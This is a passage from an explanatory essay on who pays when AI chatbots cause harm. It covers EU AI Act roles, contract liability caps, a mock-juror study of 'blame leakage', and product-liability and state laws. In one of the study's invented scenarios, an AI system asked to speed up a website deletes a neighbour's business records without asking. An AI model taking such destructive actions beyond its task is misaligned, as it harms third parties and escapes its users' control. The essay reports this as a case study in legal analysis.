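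The ruling on components is probably less important for ordinary wrappers than Garcia's lawyer Matt Bergman suggested when he called it historic. Character Technologies had its own model, so it was a developer as well as a deployer. Its founders had worked on LaMDA at Google, and Google rehired them in 2024 as part of a $2.7 billion licensing deal, though it told Law360 that the two companies were "entirely separate". The travel firm has no such relationship with its AI company, which sells it the same access as everybody else.

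The customer would therefore have to show that the model itself was defective. She has at least a plausible argument if the model misread a correct visa page, but if the page was out of date, the model worked as a good component should.

The rule also has the awkward side effect that a developer may face less legal risk if it gives its customers less help. A developer that sends engineers to help a hospital build a safe chatbot may be taking a substantial part in its design, which it would not be doing if it only provided access to the model and terms of use.

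### Providers and deployers in the EU

The EU's AI Act gives each company duties in advance, including some that require developers to help the firms that build on their models. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines a "provider" as someone who develops an AI system or model, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under their own name. It defines a "deployer" as an organisation or professional that uses an AI system under its own authority.

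The travel firm deploys its chatbot in the everyday sense, but under the Act it is normally a provider too. According to CMS's *General-purpose AI models*, a firm that offers an app built on someone else's model is the provider of the system, and the company that supplied the model has separate duties as the model's provider. A hotel that subscribes to a finished chatbot to draft its emails would usually be only a deployer.

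The distinction matters most for high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment, education or policing. Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, a deployer takes on a provider's duties if it does any of the following:

- puts its own name on a high-risk system that is already on the market
- substantially modifies such a system, in a way the original provider did not plan for and that affects its compliance or changes its purpose
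- changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk.

The Austrian regulator RTR, in *Actors*, calls such a company a "quasi-manufacturer".

A company can become a provider even if it does little technical work. The firm in Schnurr's recruiting example adds only a template and a connection, but because it uses a general-purpose system to rank job applicants, it becomes the provider of a high-risk system. He finds the case much less clear when a company gives all its staff a general assistant and the personnel department starts using it to compare candidates. A strict reading could make many ordinary employers providers.

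When a new provider takes over a system, the original one is no longer its provider but must help the new one. Amendments from July 2026 specify that this help includes sharing technical documents, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving access for testing, which would be very useful to a small wrapper. However, the original provider does not have to help if it has clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one.

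The Commission's draft guidance gives providers another reason to say so. According to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a system counts as high-risk if its provider presents it as broadly applicable and does not exclude high-risk uses. One clear exclusion could therefore both keep a general-purpose system out of the high-risk category and release its provider from helping a firm that turns it into a high-risk system anyway. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that providers of general-purpose models must still give firms that build on them information about the model's capabilities and limits, with an exception for some open-source models.

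A firm that retrains a model could also become the provider of the model itself. The European Commission (2025) suggests in its guidelines that this happens when the retraining uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. If the modifier can neither find out nor estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ arithmetic operations for models that pose systemic risks and a third of 10²³ for others. The Commission accepted that few modifications would reach these levels. A firm that only builds a thin wrapper does no training, so it would not become the model's provider in this way.

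The one-third threshold is easy to apply but a poor guide to harm. A little extra training on flattering conversations might make a companion chatbot much more dangerous to lonely teenagers while staying far below the threshold. The threshold is only indicative and the guidelines are not binding, so the Commission could take a different view of an extreme case.

Some of these duties now apply, and others do not start until 2027 or 2028.

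| Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Providers of new general-purpose models must document them for firms that build on them | 2 August 2025, with fines possible from 2 August 2026 |
| Providers of chatbots must make sure people know they are dealing with AI | 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk rules for uses such as recruitment | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk rules for safety components in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

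The travel chatbot is unlikely to count as high-risk, so the firm's main duty is to tell customers that it is AI. If the chatbot also books things, it must disclose on whose behalf it is acting, according to Mishcon de Reya's *What the EU's final AI transparency guidelines mean for providers and deployers* (2026). If it books a car, for example, that disclosure would help the driver know whom to bill. The Act does not make the firm liable to a customer for a wrong answer about visas, and the EU's rules on compensation are in a separate directive on defective products.

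### How contracts move the cost

Regardless of who is legally liable to the customer, the two companies can decide between themselves who bears the loss, in an agreement that the AI company usually writes.

OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated in November, make people who build customised versions of ChatGPT "solely responsible", as between themselves and OpenAI, for their instructions and for output based on them. OpenAI also says that its services are not intended for diagnosing or treating illness, and that users of its financial services remain responsible for their decisions. Users of its Dots agents must supervise them and are responsible for what the agents do on their behalf, so the terms assign responsibility as if the agents were tools, even though they describe them as acting for people.

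OpenAI does accept one important risk by promising to cover API customers' liability if a third party claims that their use of the output infringes intellectual property. This promise would not help the travel firm with a wrong answer about visas. Even for copyright, it does not apply if the customer ignored safety features, or if the output was "used in combination with products or services" from elsewhere. Most wrappers combine a model's output with something of their own, so a broad reading of that exception would leave them with very little protection.

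Contracts also often cap what the AI company owes. According to ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms, OpenAI's business terms limit damages to the previous 12 months' payments or $100, whichever is greater, and Google's Gemini API has a similar 12-month limit. Such caps seem normal. State of AI, an online collection of industry data, credits TermScout and Stanford's CodeX with a March 2025 finding that 88% of AI vendors cap their own liability and 33% offer indemnities for intellectual property.

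Suppose the travel firm pays $40 a month for the model, and its contract caps the AI company's liability at 12 months of fees. If the model misreads a correct visa page and 50 customers each lose $2,400, the firm could owe them $120,000. It could recover at most $480 from the AI company, even if it proved that the model's error caused the entire loss.

These terms bind only the companies that agreed to them, so a cap in the travel firm's contract with the AI company does not limit what the customer can claim from either company. But the cap determines whether the travel firm gets its money back after paying her.

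Insurance could cover the gap, depending on the policy. An insurer worried that one model could mislead thousands of people at once may exclude losses from AI. If the travel firm's policy has a broad AI exclusion, the insurer might pay when a clerk gives bad visa advice but refuse when the chatbot gives the same advice. A firm that replaces its clerks with a chatbot could therefore lose its cover for bad advice without noticing.

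### Should the deployer or the developer answer?

The main argument for holding the deployer responsible is that it chose how to use the model. The AI company sells access to a model that can write poems or debug software, and the travel firm decided to put it in front of travellers. The firm can block visa questions, add an official source or send customers to a human. If the AI company paid for every mistake, the firm would have little reason to do any of this.

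The argument is very convincing for out-of-date pages and unsuitable uses. It is weaker when the model misreads a correct page, because the firm can find such errors only by testing. If the model gets 1% of visa questions wrong, a firm that tries ten questions has about a 90% chance of seeing no mistakes. It would need to try roughly 300 for a 95% chance of seeing at least one, and it would have to repeat the test whenever the AI company changed the model.

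The firm also cannot inspect the model. A June 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement lets businesses build the model into their own applications but forbids them to reverse engineer it. This supports the case for holding the developer responsible, since only the developer can study the model directly and correct a fault for thousands of wrappers at once. The developer can also spread the cost of a fault across all its customers, while the same cost could bankrupt a firm with twelve employees.

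Developers can reasonably reply that if they had to answer for every use of their models, they would have to supervise every use or refuse to sell to small firms. Being unable to pay is also a poor excuse for being careless, just as a restaurant with no savings still has to keep its kitchen clean.

The inability to inspect the model seems a better argument than the inability to pay, but it covers only failures of the base model, and it doesn't mean the customer should have to sue the AI company. She cannot tell whether the model misread the page or the page was wrong, while the travel firm has the logs. So it makes sense for her to claim from the firm, as Moffatt did from Air Canada, and for the firm to recover from the AI company when the logs show that the model was at fault.

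A 12-month cap largely prevents that second step. A bank that spends millions on a model might negotiate a higher cap, but the travel firm probably could not.

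## Where does the blame go when the system itself cannot be at fault?

A contract decides how two companies split damages, but a jury can reduce the damages first. If the travel customer sued, jurors might find her partly at fault for not calling the embassy. They might also think the chatbot deserved much of the blame, but the law does not let them assign fault to a chatbot, so they would have to divide all of it among the customer and the companies.

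A real verdict doesn't show how much blame jurors would have given an AI system, because the system is not a party to the case. Nguyen and colleagues therefore ran an experiment in which mock jurors could first blame the system, then had to give its share of the blame to somebody else.

### Four invented lawsuits

The researchers recruited 199 Americans through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each participant judged two of four stories. In every story, a victim lost $100,000 and sued both the person who used an AI system and the company that developed and deployed it. The last column of the table shows the proportion of initial verdicts that put some fault on the AI system.

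| Story | What happened | Verdicts blaming the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Fake kidnapping | A fan made fake recordings of an influencer's voice, one of them with AI, and shared them online. A scammer played one to her husband, who paid a ransom. | 15.6% |
| Weight-loss plan | A man gave a friend an AI diet plan and added his own advice to fast. The friend had a kidney condition, and fasting put him in hospital. | 9.5% |
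| Leaked manuscript | An editor uploaded a friend's unpublished novel to an AI system, which trained on it and later reproduced long excerpts for other users. | 39.6% |
| Data loss | A restaurant owner asked an AI system to fix his slow website, and it deleted his neighbour's business records from their shared server. | 37.1% |

The participants first learned a simplified test for negligence, based on carelessness, causation and foreseeability. They then divided the fault in each story among the victim, the user, the deployer and the AI system. Next, the researchers told them that the AI system was not a legal person and could not be at fault, and asked them to divide the fault again among the other three. Finally, the participants learned some rules on how fault determines payment and divided the fault a third time, while a calculator showed what each defendant might owe.

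About 36% of participants assigned some fault to the AI system in at least one story. They did so mostly in the manuscript and data stories, where the system had clearly helped cause the harm. In the kidnapping story, nobody could show that the scammer had used the AI recording, and in the diet story, a doctor testified that the AI's plan was safe.

Participants who blamed the AI meant different things by it. One gave the AI 65% of the fault for deleting the data without asking, and put no separate blame on the company because the company "wasn't directly involved in the deletion". Another gave the AI 35% but added that it could delete files only if the deployer's settings allowed this. If blaming the AI were not an option, someone who reasons like the second participant would probably blame the company, which the first participant had already excused.

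People who saw AI as more human-like assigned it hardly more blame. At the end of the study, participants rated how well the AI systems they use can plan and control themselves, and how much those systems can feel pain and pleasure. The correlation with the AI's share of fault was 0.12 for planning and self-control and 0.11 for feelings, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Either correlation could be due to chance, and the data rule out even a moderate relationship. However, two-thirds of participants gave the lowest possible rating to both questions about feelings, so those ratings varied little. The questions also concerned everyday chatbots, not the systems in the stories, so the study does not show whether describing a system as an agent would increase its share of the blame.

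All the participants had at least a bachelor's degree, unlike many real jurors, and each decided alone.

### How much blame leaked?

Nguyen and colleagues call it "blame leakage" when blame moves from the AI system to the user or the victim instead of the deployer. How common it is depends on who should have been blamed.

Three participants happened to divide the fault for the leaked manuscript identically at first: 10% to the victim, 40% to the deployer, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI system. When they had to remove the AI, they did different things with its 15%.

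One participant gave the AI's whole share to the deployer, so that the victim had 10%, the deployer 55% and the user 35%. The researchers' absolute measure counts this as no leakage, much as an employer answers for an employee's share of the fault. It counts a leak whenever the deployer takes on less than the AI's whole share, ignoring small differences. On this measure, blame leaked in 71 of the 97 verdicts that had blamed the AI, or 73%. The leaked blame went only to the user in 31 verdicts, only to the victim in 23, and to both in 17.

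Another participant kept the three remaining parties in the same proportions. Their shares added up to 85% when the AI held the other 15%, so scaling them up to 100% gives the victim about 12%, the deployer 47% and the user 41%. The deployer has taken on only about 7 of the AI's 15 points, but this participant may not have changed their mind about anybody. The proportional measure therefore counts a leak only if the deployer ends up with less than its scaled-up share.

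The third participant gave the victim 25%, the deployer 30% and the user 45%. The deployer's share fell by ten points even though the participant had more blame to distribute, so this is a leak on both measures. On the proportional measure, blame leaked in 26 of 95 verdicts, or 27%. (The researchers left out two verdicts that had given the AI all the fault, because there was nothing to scale up.)

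The 73% figure probably overestimates unfair blame. It rests on the assumption that the deployer should absorb the AI's whole share, which the researchers use for comparison but don't endorse. Judging by the percentages in the table, about 25 of the 97 verdicts came from the kidnapping and diet stories, in which the deployer had done nothing to cause the harm. Jurors who moved the AI's share elsewhere in those stories were arguably following the facts.

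The 27% figure has the opposite weakness. It misses the cases in which blaming the AI protects the deployer most. If a participant gives 65% of the blame to the AI and none to the deployer, scaling up the deployer's share still gives zero. The proportional measure cannot show a shortfall, even if the user and the victim take on the whole 65%.

Some of the changes may also have come from people reconsidering their first answers. No comparison group divided the fault twice with the AI as an option both times, so it is unclear how much the percentages would have changed anyway.

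### What leaked blame costs a victim

American courts use the percentages to calculate compensation. The rules for doing so, known as apportionment rules, vary by state. They must determine what happens when the victim is partly at fault and when one of the defendants cannot pay.

Most states use some form of comparative negligence, which reduces a victim's compensation by the victim's share of the fault. Under contributory negligence, a victim who is even 1% at fault gets nothing. Matthiesen, Wickert & Lehrer's *Contributory Negligence/Comparative Fault Laws in All 50 States* (2018), a law firm's chart updated in June 2026, lists Alabama, Maryland, North Carolina, Virginia and the District of Columbia as the places that keep this rule. In many of the states that compare fault, a victim whose share reaches 50% or 51% also gets nothing. Florida adopted such a limit for most negligence cases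 in 2023, and Louisiana followed in January 2026.

Under proportionate liability, each defendant pays only its own share, so if one has no money, the victim bears that share of the loss. Joint and several liability instead lets the victim collect the whole award from any defendant at fault.

The table applies these rules to the manuscript story's $100,000 loss, using comparative negligence throughout. The last row is an illustration, not a result from the study, and shows how a strict tool framing would shift the AI's whole share to the user.

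| Who takes the AI's 15%? | Victim / deployer / user | Both can pay | User cannot pay: proportionate | User cannot pay: joint and several |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The deployer | 10 / 55 / 35 | $90,000 | $55,000 | $90,000 |
| Everyone, in proportion | 12 / 47 / 41 | $88,000 | $47,000 | $88,000 |
| The victim and user, who also take some of the deployer's share | 25 / 30 / 45 | $75,000 | $30,000 | $75,000 |
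| The user (illustration) | 10 / 40 / 50 | $90,000 | $40,000 | $90,000 |

If the user can pay, it makes no difference to the victim whether the AI's share goes to the deployer or the user. But if the user has no money, the victim receives $15,000 less under proportionate liability with the tool framing than in the first row.

Blame shifted to the victim reduces the award under both proportionate and joint and several liability. If liability were proportionate and the user could not pay, the participant's 25/30/45 split would leave the victim with $25,000 less than the split in the first row. Of that loss, $15,000 comes from blaming the victim more and $10,000 from shifting blame from the deployer to the user. Joint and several liability would restore only the $10,000.

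Under contributory negligence, the victim would get nothing in any row. The product framing could help, because this defence generally does not apply to strict liability claims, according to Bloomberg Law's *Contributory Negligence and Apportionment of Fault*. A slightly careless victim in Maryland might therefore recover much more by claiming that the product was defective than by claiming that the company was careless.

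A small shift in blame can greatly change what a victim recovers when a defendant's share is near a legal threshold. Some states impose joint and several liability only on a defendant with most of the fault. If the threshold is 51% and the user cannot pay, a deployer with 55% of the fault owes the victim $90,000, while one with 47% owes $47,000, so the eight-point difference costs the victim $43,000. Nora Freeman Engstrom, a law professor at Stanford, describes a similar "knife-edge problem" for victims in The Wall Street Journal's *Comparative-Negligence Laws & Car-Accident Claims* (2026). A victim who is 50.1% at fault may get nothing, while one who is 49.9% at fault may get a substantial sum.

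Jurors' fault percentages seem too rough for such thresholds. Nguyen and colleagues asked participants whether each party had caused the harm, intended it, had a duty to prevent it and could have prevented it. These answers predicted quite well which of two parties would get more fault. But when participants gave identical answers about two parties, they assigned them shares of fault within ten points of each other only 37% of the time.

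### Did the rules change the verdicts?

A juror who dislikes a harsh rule can sometimes avoid it by adjusting the percentages of fault. If a victim who is 50% at fault gets nothing, the juror can write 49%. Nguyen and colleagues tested this by teaching some participants a rule with a threshold and others only comparative negligence and proportionate liability.

After learning about a threshold, participants crossed it in only 10 of 258 verdicts, compared with 3 of 131 in the group that had not learned about any threshold. None of the four rules tested had a statistically significant effect by itself, but together they increased the proportion of verdicts on the side favouring the victim by 3.9 percentage points, with a plausible range of 0.3 to 7.6.

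A few participants seem to have considered the money. One reduced the victim's fault from 50% to 49% but gave the same reasons as before. Another raised the deployer's share from 10% to exactly 51%, assuming that the deployer had led the user to think the manuscript would be safe, though the story did not say so. None of the participants who explained such a change mentioned its financial effect.

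The study gives only limited reassurance about real juries. Its test of contributory negligence was weak, because only 23% of the relevant verdicts initially assigned the victim between 1% and 20% of the blame, where a small change could have saved the claim. Participants also did not know whether the user could pay, whereas a real juror might guess that a restaurant owner has less money than an AI company. Nguyen and colleagues cite Best and Donohue's study of real verdicts, which found that juries were less likely to assign a victim more than 50% of the blame in states where this would bar compensation. Those states may differ in other ways, but the finding suggests that thresholds can influence jurors more than they did in this experiment.

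### The moral crumple zone

Blame for the failures of automated systems tended to fall on the wrong people long before chatbots, according to the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish. Her paper *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) uses the term for a person who is blamed for a system's failure despite having had only limited control over it. The term refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, though a moral crumple zone protects the technology at the expense of the nearest human operator.

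One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, which made the accident much worse. Newspapers blamed human error in their headlines, although the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a crucial tank and the plant's managers had ignored earlier problems with clogged filters.

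Another is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and a pilot raised the nose when he should have lowered it. French investigators also pointed to poor training and to the way the plane's systems gave feedback. Airbus already knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them. American news coverage still focused on the pilots.

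Elish also discusses the Uber test car that killed a woman in Arizona in 2018 as she crossed a road with her bicycle. Uber's software failed to recognise her, and the car's original automatic braking did not work in self-driving mode. Within days, the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which applies Elish's idea to newer AI systems, reports that prosecutors charged the driver with negligent homicide. It argues that companies now shift liability to users and contractors in a similar way by keeping a "human in the loop".

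These accidents show that the press and officials can focus on an operator and neglect the design, but not how much blame each party deserved. The operators and pilots made serious mistakes, and the Uber driver may have been streaming a television programme. Elish's article concerns public blame, mostly in the United States, and leaves legal liability aside. It includes a counterexample, the Therac-25 radiation machine. Its operators had almost no way of knowing it had malfunctioned, and victims sued the manufacturer.

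The mock jurors' verdicts fit the idea only partly. Jurors moved some of the AI's blame to the user, the nearest equivalent of an operator, in 48 of 97 verdicts on the absolute measure but only 16 of 95 on the proportional measure. In many verdicts they also moved blame to the victim, who was not operating anything. Elish gives one similar example, in which human drivers were blamed for rear-ending Google's self-driving cars, although the cars' unusual driving may have confused the drivers.

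The explanation differs too. In the accidents Elish studied, people treated the technology as faultless and looked for a human mistake. The participants in Nguyen and colleagues' study had already decided the AI was at fault, and reassigned its share of the blame to others only because the law required them to.

*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* tests Elish's idea more directly. Its four experiments, with about 1,800 participants in total, described a two-member team at a bank that made a mistake, such as rejecting loan applicants unfairly, without showing which member had caused it. Participants rated a human member 7 to 14 points more responsible, on a 100-point scale, when the other member was an AI than when it was another human. They did so even when they had to imagine being the human member.

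Elish would predict roughly this result, though the study was not preregistered and covered only bank loans. The extra responsibility may also be partly fair, because a loan officer usually has more authority to overrule software than to overrule a colleague. But if she has to approve 300 recommendations a day, that authority means little, and she looks much more like a crumple zone.

### Should one careless company pay for everyone?

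Nguyen and colleagues propose a special rule for harm from generative AI. Two or more careless deployers or users who unintentionally cause a single harm would be jointly and severally liable for it. A company that had taken reasonable care would still pay nothing.

The main argument for this is that users often have less money than AI companies. The law firm Kennedys gives the general rationale that leaving an innocent victim without compensation seems worse than overcharging someone who was slightly at fault. The rule could also make companies more careful. In the data story, the deployer could easily have made its system require confirmation before deleting files, and would have more reason to do so if it might have to pay for its customers' carelessness as well as its own.

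There are precedents in Nevada and Oregon, which generally use proportionate liability for negligence but make exceptions for some kinds of pollution. California may already go further for defective products. White and Williams report that companies in a product's chain of distribution can be jointly responsible for the victim's whole loss there, although the state's courts disagree about this. If a chatbot counted as a product in California, a travel firm and its AI supplier might both be in the chain.

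The usual objection is that a party barely at fault can end up paying for nearly everything. *Walt Disney World Co. v. Wood* (Grimes, 1987) is an example. In 1971 Aloysia Wood was driving a small car on a Walt Disney World ride when her fiancé rammed it from behind. A jury found her 14% at fault, him 85% and Disney 1%, and put her damages at $75,000. The court ordered Disney to pay 86% of the damages, or $64,500, although its 1% share would have been $750.

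Florida's Supreme Court upheld the order four to three and left any change in the rule to the legislature. Justice Grimes's majority opinion quotes several arguments for the rule from an Illinois court. One is that a defendant's carelessness can be a cause of the entire injury, whatever percentage a jury assigns to it. Another is that a careless victim endangers only herself, while a careless defendant endangers other people.

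Chief Justice McDonald replied in dissent that a victim with only one defendant always bears the risk that the defendant cannot pay. He saw no reason to shift that risk to another defendant merely because there are two. He also pointed out that the rule applies to small businesses, which a large award could ruin. Florida has since abolished joint and several liability, according to Rumberger's *Potential Exposure Under Florida’s Evolving Joint and Several Liability Landscape*.

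McDonald's point about small businesses is especially relevant to AI. The proposal works well when the deployer is a large company and the user is an individual, but much less well when the deployer is as small as the travel firm. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge this drawback but think that stronger incentives for safety justify it.

The proposal depends on juries reliably telling a little fault from none, and the experiment gives some reason to doubt that they would. One participant at first put all the blame for the fake kidnapping on the user. After learning about joint and several liability, this participant assigned 10% to the deployer without explanation, although there was no evidence in the story that the deployer's system had contributed. That change would have exposed the deployer to $90,000 in liability. However, only two of the 68 verdicts under this rule raised a blameless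 deployer's share above zero, and one juror cannot normally decide a case alone.

One compromise is to divide the missing share among everyone else at fault. Nguyen and colleagues mention a model law and several state statutes that do this in proportion to fault, and a California case in which a partly careless victim had to bear some of the shortfall. If the fiancé had been unable to pay, Disney and Wood would have split his share 1 to 14, and Disney would have paid $5,000 in total. In the manuscript story, with the shares at 10/40/50 and a user who cannot pay, the deployer would owe $80,000. This seems fairer than either extreme, because what each party owes still depends heavily on how careless it was.

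Neither approach does much about blame that shifts to the victim. That blame went to the victim alone in 23 of the 97 verdicts. The user and the victim were different people in all four stories, but they are the same person in the travel case and in most of the lawsuits over suicides. Any blame that shifts to the travel customer as a user also reduces her compensation as a victim, and joint and several liability cannot restore that compensation.

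A rule that automatically added the AI's share to the deployer's would protect her better. Courts already do something similar with employees. In *Spencer v. Johnson*, a Pennsylvania case, a jury put 19% of the fault on an employee and 45% on the employer, and the court held the employer responsible for the combined 64%. To apply this to AI, a court would have to ask jurors how much the system was at fault before telling them that the company is responsible for the system's share. The company could object that some of that share came from a careless prompt.

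## What have legislators chosen?

Courts could decide case by case to add an AI system's share of the fault to the company's, but a legislature could make that the rule with a one-sentence law. The main laws so far take other approaches. The European Union has classified software as a product, California has barred one defense, and Colorado has divided fault between developers and deployers for one kind of claim. Members of Congress have produced many bills and drafts, but none has become law.

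### Software as a product in Europe

The European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) replaces rules from 1985. It imposes strict liability on manufacturers and counts software as a product, whether it runs on the buyer's device or on a company's servers. A European court should therefore not need to decide whether ChatGPT is a product or a service, a question still open in the Californian lawsuits.

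The new rules cover only products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. Member states have until the same day to write them into national law, as EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* notes. A victim generally can't sue a private company under a directive itself, so in a country that misses the deadline, she would have to rely on the existing national rules, which judges should interpret in line with the Directive as far as the wording allows.

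A chatbot that was already on the market stays under the old rules unless it is modified substantially enough to count as a new product. A software update or the system's continuous learning can be enough. Where safety law sets no other threshold, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the maker's first risk assessment did not foresee, and makes the product more dangerous or dangerous in a new way. OpenAI regularly replaces the models behind ChatGPT, so lawyers may well argue about when ChatGPT came under the Directive.

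A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider how people will foreseeably use the product, including predictable misuse by groups such as children, and whether it can learn after its release. A warning alone cannot make a dangerous product safe. According to the preamble, a company whose product can start to behave in unexpected ways should still have to pay for the harm that results. A preamble only guides interpretation, but this passage has much the same effect as making an employer answer for an employee's share of the fault.

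The preamble also states that information is not a product, so the rules do not cover the contents of an e-book. How this applies to chatbots is unclear, because a chatbot is software, but the harm it does comes mostly from what it tells people. A family could argue that the software lacked a way to end conversations about suicide, and the company could reply that the complaint is really about information. European courts may draw a line much like Judge Conway's in *Garcia*, between an app's design and the ideas in it.

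### What a European victim has to prove

Claimants still have to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the Directive makes this easier. Someone with a plausible claim can ask the court to order the company to disclose evidence, and if the company doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court also presumes a defect if the product didn't meet mandatory safety rules or obviously malfunctioned, like a glass bottle that explodes in normal use. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect, or its role in the harm, is likely, and doesn't have to explain how the model works internally. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

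How much this helps depends on the country, because some national courts normally require a high probability. If a safer design would have prevented six in ten of a chatbot's harmful replies, the defect might count as a likely cause of the harm, but six in ten is well short of a high probability. If it would have prevented only three in ten, the easier test probably wouldn't help the claimant.

The Directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or private data. It excludes purely financial loss, invasions of privacy and discrimination, and only human beings can claim. The travel customer would get nothing for her $2,400. The neighbour in the mock jurors' data-loss story would also get nothing, because the deleted records belonged to a business. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) makes a similar point about JPMorgan, which leaves its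 clients to bear the losses caused by its AI agent. A company that sells an agent under its own brand will be liable even when it is not at fault if the agent injures someone, but not if the agent causes only financial loss.

### Who pays under the Directive

Suppose the travel firm's chatbot tells a customer that she doesn't need a yellow fever vaccination. She catches the disease, which costs her €30,000 in lost wages and medical bills. Assume a court treats the answer as a software defect rather than mere information.

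The travel firm put its own name on the chatbot, so it counts as a manufacturer even though it never trained the model. The AI company would probably count as the maker of a component. If the model was defective, the customer could claim the whole €30,000 from either company, and neither could use a contract to reduce what it owes her. The AI company would not be liable if it proved that the defect came from the travel firm's design, such as an out-of-date health page in the prompt.

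A company also becomes a manufacturer if it substantially modifies someone else's product and supplies it, although it can avoid liability for parts that its changes did not affect. This could apply to a firm that gives a general model a little extra training and sells it as a romantic companion. The firm might have to compensate a user harmed by the companion even if it was far below the AI Act's threshold for becoming a model provider.

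Under the Directive, a manufacturer can't reduce its liability by blaming a third party whose conduct also contributed to the harm. But a court can reduce or refuse compensation if the victim was careless. Compensation can therefore depend heavily on whether the person who typed the prompt is also the person who was harmed.

Companies keep some protections too:

- Makers of open-source software are exempt if they develop and supply it outside any commercial activity.
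- Small software suppliers can have the companies that build on their software agree not to recover the cost of a defect from them. This helps a start-up that supplies a model. It does nothing for the travel firm, which is just as small but is buying the software.
- A manufacturer can avoid liability if the most advanced scientific knowledge available could not have revealed the defect.

The last of these defences is in tension with the passage on unexpected behaviour. It should rarely help a company whose chatbot invented a fact, since developers have known for years that models do this. It might help if a model did something no researcher had seen or predicted, but that is also when a victim most needs the promise that manufacturers remain liable. Member states can remove this defence for particular kinds of product if they have a good enough public-interest reason.

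### The directive that Europe dropped

The European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, in 2022. It would have made it easier to prove claims based on carelessness, which can cover losses that the product rules leave out. The Commission withdrew it in 2025 as part of an effort to simplify EU law and make the bloc more competitive, according to *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026).

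The withdrawal is still controversial. In a European Parliament debate in October 2026, the Socialist Alex Agius Saliba called it "a big mistake" and asked for the proposal back. Kim van Sparrentak, a Green, said that when a phone charger explodes, people hold the manufacturer liable and don't call the charger innovative. She wants a liability act that also covers the testing and development of AI. Arba Kokalari, from the centre-right, replied that the EU already has a full rulebook in the AI Act. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) recounts that Henna Virkkunen, who runs the Commission's technology policy, had repeatedly given a similar answer about the risks of autonomous agents at a summit in Dublin.

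The charger is a weak example, because the new product rules would already make a software company pay if its defective product injured someone at home. Van Sparrentak's point about testing is much better. If an AI agent damaged a company's servers during another company's test, the owner of the servers could not claim under those rules, because only human beings can claim and the agent may never have been on the market. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI governance, told Jahangir that several members of the Parliament had raised this sort of gap.

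Kokalari's answer doesn't fill the gap. The AI Act gives companies duties according to their roles, and regulators can fine companies that breach those duties, but the fines don't compensate victims. A better argument for her side would be that victims can already sue for carelessness under national law, which is true, although the withdrawn directive would have made their claims easier to prove.

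Some support for liability comes from the industry. Stanciuc cites a Politico report that Sam Altman has suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

### California bans an excuse

California's AB 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026, bars defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing in their defense that the system caused the harm autonomously (*Civil Code section 1714.46*). The bill passed its final Assembly vote 78 to 0, according to LegiScan's *CA AB316*.

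The law rules out the version of the agent framing in which the model takes the blame instead of the company. The law firm Baker Botts writes that some developers had tried this defence. It connects the law to a 1979 remark from IBM that a computer cannot be held accountable. The law does not call AI a product, though, and a claimant still has to establish negligence or some other basis for liability.

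Under the law, defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability, raise any other affirmative defence, and present evidence that somebody else was at fault. If the travel customer sued in California, the firm could not argue that its chatbot had acted on its own, but it could argue that it had tested the chatbot carefully, that the AI company had supplied a bad model, or that she should have called the embassy.

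A developer may not tell the jury that its model acted autonomously, but it may still argue that nobody could have predicted what the model did. This argument about foreseeability is the most likely way around the ban, and in many cases it will be nearly the same as the banned one. Unlike a claim that the model acted by itself, though, it raises the question of what the developer knew and tested, so evidence of skipped tests or ignored reports can defeat it.

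AB 316 also does little to prevent the leakage that Nguyen and colleagues found. After learning that an AI system could not be at fault, their mock jurors moved its blame to the user or the victim. A defendant in California can still encourage jurors to do this.

### Colorado divides the fault

Colorado passed a broad AI Act in 2024 and replaced it in May 2026 with a narrower law covering automated tools that materially influence important decisions about people. The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) lists the areas covered, including employment, housing, lending, insurance and health care. The law's duties start on 1 January 2027, although Davis Wright Tremaine warned in May that a legal challenge by xAI could delay the law (*Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency*, 2026).

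Developers will have to give deployers documents describing the tool's intended uses and known limitations. Deployers will have to tell people when they use such a tool, explain its role after an unfavourable decision, and offer meaningful human review on request. The attorney general enforces these duties, and individuals get no new right to sue over them.

Section 6-1-1707 applies to lawsuits people can already bring under Colorado's discrimination laws. It requires courts to divide fault between the developer and the deployer according to how much each contributed to the violation. Suppose an employer uses a screening tool that unlawfully rejects an applicant, her damages are $50,000, and the developer is 60% at fault. The developer would owe $30,000 and the employer $20,000. If the employer went bankrupt, she would probably get only $30,000, because the law does not create joint and several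 liability beyond what other law allows.

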